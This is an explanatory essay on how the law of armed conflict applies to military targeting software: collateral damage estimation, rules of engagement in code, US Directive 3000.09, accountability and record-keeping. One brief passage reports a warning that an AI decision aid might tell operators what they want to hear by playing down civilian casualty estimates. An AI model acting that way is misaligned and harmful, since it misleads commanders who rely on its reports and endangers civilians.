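A commander is not entirely free to choose what evidence officers need before an attack, because the law of armed conflict sets a minimum. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, gives the fullest statement of the duties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of the same duties as customary law. They fall on the people who plan and decide attacks, and three of them matter most for decision aids:

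- **Distinction:** Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

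### Which parts of the duties fit into rules

Each duty contains some parts that a program can check and some that a person has to evaluate.

| Duty | What a written rule can do | What a person has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Block strikes on listed hospitals and schools | Whether this building is a military objective today |
| Proportionality | Estimate blast and casualties, and refer high estimates upwards | Whether the expected harm would be excessive |
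| Precautions | Require a recent image and a named approver | Whether another check is feasible, or a warning would let the enemy escape |

A no-strike list is the simplest of these rules, but it works only if somebody checks targets against it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the hospital was on the no-strike list. General John Campbell, the US commander there, said the following month that the crew had taken off without the list. Their headquarters had access to it and received the hospital's coordinates a minute before the aircraft fired, but nobody there noticed the match. A program could have compared the coordinates with the list almost instantly.

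An officer who knows only that a building is missing from the no-strike list has not verified that it is a military target. In comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal determinations, although they may use software to inform them. In its view, relying on a single program's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available information.

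### Collateral damage estimation

The US military's procedure for estimating harm to civilians shows how far written rules can go. A 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now public, describes five levels of analysis. Details may have changed since, but the outline is as follows:

1. Confirm that the target is valid, and check for civilian or protected sites near it.
2. Check whether broad types of weapon would keep those sites outside the hazard area.
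3. Check particular warheads and fuses.
4. Refine the estimate, for example by changing the aiming point or the direction of attack.
5. If civilian sites are still at risk, estimate the casualties.

The procedure resembles a fast-and-frugal tree because the analysis can stop early if a suitable weapon keeps civilians outside the hazard area. Riskier strikes go to a higher commander.

An invented example shows how the last level works. A weapons store stands beside a block of flats that holds 40 people at night and 10 during the day. The hazard area covers half the block, and analysts expect a quarter of the people inside that half to die or suffer serious injuries. The estimates are

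night: 40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5

day: 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

If a general must approve any strike with an estimate above three, a colonel may approve the daytime attack but not the one at night. The daytime estimate is based on the assumption that most residents go out during the day. If they are staying at home because of the fighting, the daytime estimate should also be five, and the colonel is approving a strike that should have gone to the general.

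The 2009 instruction warns that the method does not account for passers-by nobody knew about, weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions. Leaving out secondary explosions is particularly serious when the target is a weapons store, because the ammunition may do much more damage than the bomb that sets it off.

Proportionality also depends on the target's military value, so even a perfect casualty estimate would not settle it. Five expected casualties might be lawful if the store held rockets that the enemy was about to fire at a town, and excessive if it held old uniforms. The threshold of three determines who decides, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike below it can still be unlawful if the target has almost no military value.

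Requiring a senior person's approval does not guarantee restraint. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary had to approve strikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. That record alone doesn't show whether the proposals were all sound or the review was a formality.

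Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a future system that would recalculate the estimate as conditions change. In their example, a target is preparing to leave, and the only munition available in time has a larger blast radius. The system saves time by updating the estimate, which leaves an officer, the commander and a military lawyer more time to weigh the greater danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

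Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that an AI system might give its operators the answers they want, for instance by playing down an estimate that would complicate the mission. A fixed formula avoids this problem because the same inputs always give the same answer. But an officer who wants a lower number can still get one by entering the daytime occupancy for a night attack.

### Rules of engagement in software

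Rules of engagement are already written orders, so loading them into a computer looks like a small step. Joshua Sanders, a US Navy officer, tried to work out what this would involve for defence against ballistic missiles. Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, argues that people are too slow to do more than override the system. The proposed design has ten numbered "shoot if" policies. They include these conditions:

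- Three sources report the threat, or two do and an authorised operator accepts the shortfall.
- The system's database is no more than 10 days old.
- The interceptor has at least an 80% chance of success.
- The threat is behaving as the database predicts.
- No senior leader has overridden the shot.

The wording of the "shoot if" policies shows how hard they are to translate into code. Read literally, each policy would be enough on its own to justify firing, so a recently updated database would justify firing at anything. Sanders clearly treats the policies as constraints, so a programmer would have to write them as "do not shoot unless".

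Some of the conditions are also doubtful as military judgements. If an interceptor had a 70% chance of hitting a missile on its way to a city, the system would hold fire, although a miss would cost only the interceptor. Firing two, with independent chances, would raise the probability of a hit to

1 − 0.3² = 91%.

An 80% threshold makes sense only as a way to save interceptors for later missiles, so a commander should set it according to how many remain. The condition about normal behaviour could let a new type of missile through because it manoeuvres unexpectedly. The requirement for three sources is more useful because it guards against false tracks.

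### Constraints on unmanned systems

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a later study funded by the missile maker Raytheon, proposes written constraints for unmanned vehicles that may be far from their commander. People write mission orders in a structured vocabulary that both they and the machine can read, and software checks the orders for contradictions. Each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or an exception, such as a possible breach of an ethical constraint, and the orders specify what the vehicle does next in each case.

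The approach came from experience with two underwater vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School. The controls of the first, *Phoenix*, imitated human reasoning, and researchers concluded that they could not in general prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, *Aries*, they used a simpler design with a limited set of states and checked every possible outcome. With three results per phase, an eight-phase mission without loops has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of results, which a computer can check easily.

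The hardest of the study's four scenarios involves a hospital ship. An enemy makes the ship appear to be transmitting a warship's signals, and a swarm of robots attacks it if they react immediately. Under the proposed constraints, the robots must wait for a person to confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. Checks on the orders can establish that this requirement is present and that no other order contradicts it, but not which ship is transmitting. The safeguard therefore still depends on the person who answers the robots' request.

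Human approval depends on a working radio link. If the enemy jams it, robots that must wait for permission will not attack a hospital ship by mistake, but they will not defend their own fleet from a real warship either. ARI regards lost communications as the strongest military case for autonomy and as the situation in which an error is hardest to stop. Before the robots leave, the commander has to choose whether to risk a mistaken attack or an undefended fleet.

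### The problem of "hostile intent"

Some terms in the rules of engagement cannot be translated into machine rules. The US standing rules of 2005 allowed troops to fire in self-defence when they met hostile intent, defined as "the threat of imminent use of force", but added that "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises this definition as vague and too broad, and notes that NATO's rules were narrower.

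A programmer who defines the terms in standing rules can end up settling questions about the use of force that the people who wrote the rules left open. For example, a drone's camera shows a man digging beside a road at night, who may be burying a bomb or repairing an irrigation ditch. A program can measure how long he has been digging and how far he is from the next convoy, but somebody has to decide which measurements amount to hostile intent. If the programmer defines "imminent" as within ten minutes, the man is not yet a threat when the convoy is an hour away, but he may be if the programmer chooses two hours.

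Procedures can reduce civilian harm without defining "hostile intent". According to UN figures cited by the Harvard clinic, three kinds of operation killed 2,050 civilians in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013, about 70% of the civilian deaths caused by international and Afghan government forces. All three often involved judgements of hostile intent, though nobody has published how many of the deaths resulted from mistaken judgements. Civilian deaths from these operations fell after commanders issued stricter directives on each kind.

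| Operation | Deaths in 2008 | Deaths in 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 552 | 118 | −79% |
| Checkpoint and convoy shootings | 41 | 31 | −24% |

These figures are not adjusted for changes in the amount of fighting, so the directives may not explain all of the decline. The larger decline was again in air strikes, which higher headquarters had to approve. The clinic recommends a narrower definition, more realistic training and better knowledge of local customs, none of which requires software.

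### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

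Whether the directive covers a function can depend on where the software runs. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies and prioritises possible targets for an operator to select. The directive therefore applies if a missile battery's own computer ranks the targets, but it generally does not apply to a program at headquarters that ranks the same targets if staff then send the list to the battery.

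As NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes, the rules of engagement constrain the use of AI, and the law of armed conflict applies whatever tool an officer uses. But the directive's special reviews and tests do not cover advisory software, even though it could put a school on a target list.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but press coverage up to early December contains no report of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and human judgement, so an update might loosen the existing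 rules without filling the gap.

CSIS would fill the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add guidelines for human oversight of decision-support systems to the directive, and require legal reviews of these systems as a "means or method of warfare". Either change could be too broad if it also covered fuel calculators. A workable rule would cover only software that nominates, ranks or describes targets, or estimates civilian harm. It should include rule-based programs, because a program that uses an out-of-date no-strike list can be as deadly as one that uses a bad neural network.

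Military doctrine is moving towards more automation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges that clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

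Congress may set its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would make human judgement over the use of force a legal requirement. Systems would have to let operators intervene and keep records of target-selection data and logic. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to test them against adversaries who adapt, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

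None of this was law by 17 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, the full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to notice an alert but not to check a radar track, and the rule would not help with a target list that staff compiled days earlier.

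### International positions

International talks have also concentrated on weapons, and even there, states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The UN General Assembly took a wider view in December 2024, affirming in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution does not specify what an officer must check before accepting a recommendation.

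America's allies have accepted broader principles than those in Directive 3000.09. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI in defence call for clear human responsibility and for applications whose workings people can trace. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration, not legally binding, that dozens of countries have endorsed. It counts decision-support systems among military AI capabilities and calls for documentation that defence personnel can audit.

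The ICRC wants users of decision-support programs to be able to understand and challenge the output and check it against another source, and to have enough time to deliberate. It considers rule-based programs more predictable and easier to explain than learned models, but less useful for complex assessments with unknown variables that nobody can encode. It urges particular caution about learned systems that recommend courses of action or make predictions.

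### Does responsibility blur?

Suppose a captain approves a strike on a building that a program has labelled an ammunition store, and it turns out to be a bakery. The captain relied on the program. Its developers didn't choose the target, the analyst added the building to its data years ago, and the colonel only set the number of targets per day. Each contributed to the deaths, but none meant to hit a bakery. Since war crimes generally require intent or a similar degree of fault, a court might convict nobody.

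The ICRC insists that people remain responsible, but concedes that decision-support systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a system shapes the decision before it reaches a person, since a commander never learns about the options the system left out.

People can also wrongly blame the nearest operator for a system that the operator barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a plausible example.

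Commanders have always relied on scouts, maps and staff officers, any of which can be wrong, and the law judges commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German general, on the charge of laying waste to northern Norway. He had done so because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges found that the danger had looked real to him. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected from an attack. Both approaches could apply to a commander who relied on a program.

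In its strict legal sense, "command responsibility" makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit decision aids exactly, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A commander's responsibility for relying on a program comes mainly from the duties to verify the target and take precautions, which apply to the commander personally.

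The reply is convincing about who has the duty, but leaves a practical problem of proof. A commander who relies on a well-tested program and has an hour to review each target may be acting reasonably, even if the result is a terrible mistake. It is much harder to defend a commander who has read that the program mislabels one civilian building in ten and still approves a target every 43 seconds. An inquiry can tell these cases apart only if it can find out what the commander knew.

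Criminal courts can leave honest mistakes unpunished even when no AI is involved. After the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Software could make such outcomes more common by giving more people a believable reason for not knowing. Even without criminal charges, an army can discipline or retrain people for carelessness, and the state remains responsible for what its forces do.

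Written rules make it easier to identify who made a decision, but they also give people an excuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, had followed the rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would prevent everyone from blaming someone else, but the named person could become a scapegoat if they can't correct the database or slow the pace. An army should also name the people who approved the rule, who maintain the data and who set the number of targets.

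### Records for an inquiry

Investigators need different records for each possible failure.

| Question | Record | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule unsafe? | The version in force, its approver and the reasons for its thresholds | The officer who approved it |
| Were the facts wrong? | Every input, with its source and date | The unit that maintains the data |
| Did the program apply the rule correctly? | The conditions it checked, its output and earlier test results | The developer and the testers |
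| What did the approving officer know? | The screen as it appeared, the evidence the officer opened and any objections | The approving officer |
| Was a proper review possible? | Targets per day, staffing and known error rates | The commander |

Investigators need a dated history of the rules because people change them, sometimes just after an accident. Suppose a program at an artillery headquarters refers any target within 500 metres of a school to the commander. On Monday a colonel reduces the distance to 300 metres because the guns are responding too slowly. On Tuesday shells aimed at a target 400 metres from a school hit the school, and on Wednesday the staff restore the old limit. An investigator who sees only the current rule will conclude that the program failed or that somebody bypassed it. With a dated history, the investigator can see who changed the limit and why.

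The investigator also needs the list of schools as it stood on Tuesday. With that list and the old rule, the investigator can rerun a rule-based program to reproduce its decision exactly, and can test whether the 500-metre limit would have stopped the strike. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 is a possible template for records of learned models, although it covers writing software rather than choosing targets. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use.

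Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to preserve readable traces of a model's reasoning. An investigator could use these to find a mistake, but they may be false, so the inputs and outputs are better evidence. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures for mission orders, which would help to prove who issued an order and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the officer had understood it.

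A program can log a commander's judgement of proportionality only if the commander writes it down. One or two sentences written before the strike would be enough to state what military advantage the commander expects and why it justifies the estimated harm. An explanation written afterwards is much weaker evidence, because by then the commander knows how many people died.

The Senate committee's bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would be most useful if people reported mistakes that had harmed nobody, such as putting a hospital on a target list, even if an officer removed it in time. People may keep quiet if they expect punishment. The Harvard clinic notes that US Army guidance warns against an "overly punitive environment" when investigators collect information about civilian casualties. An army could promise not to discipline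 anyone on the basis of their own near-miss report, while keeping the original logs available to criminal investigators.
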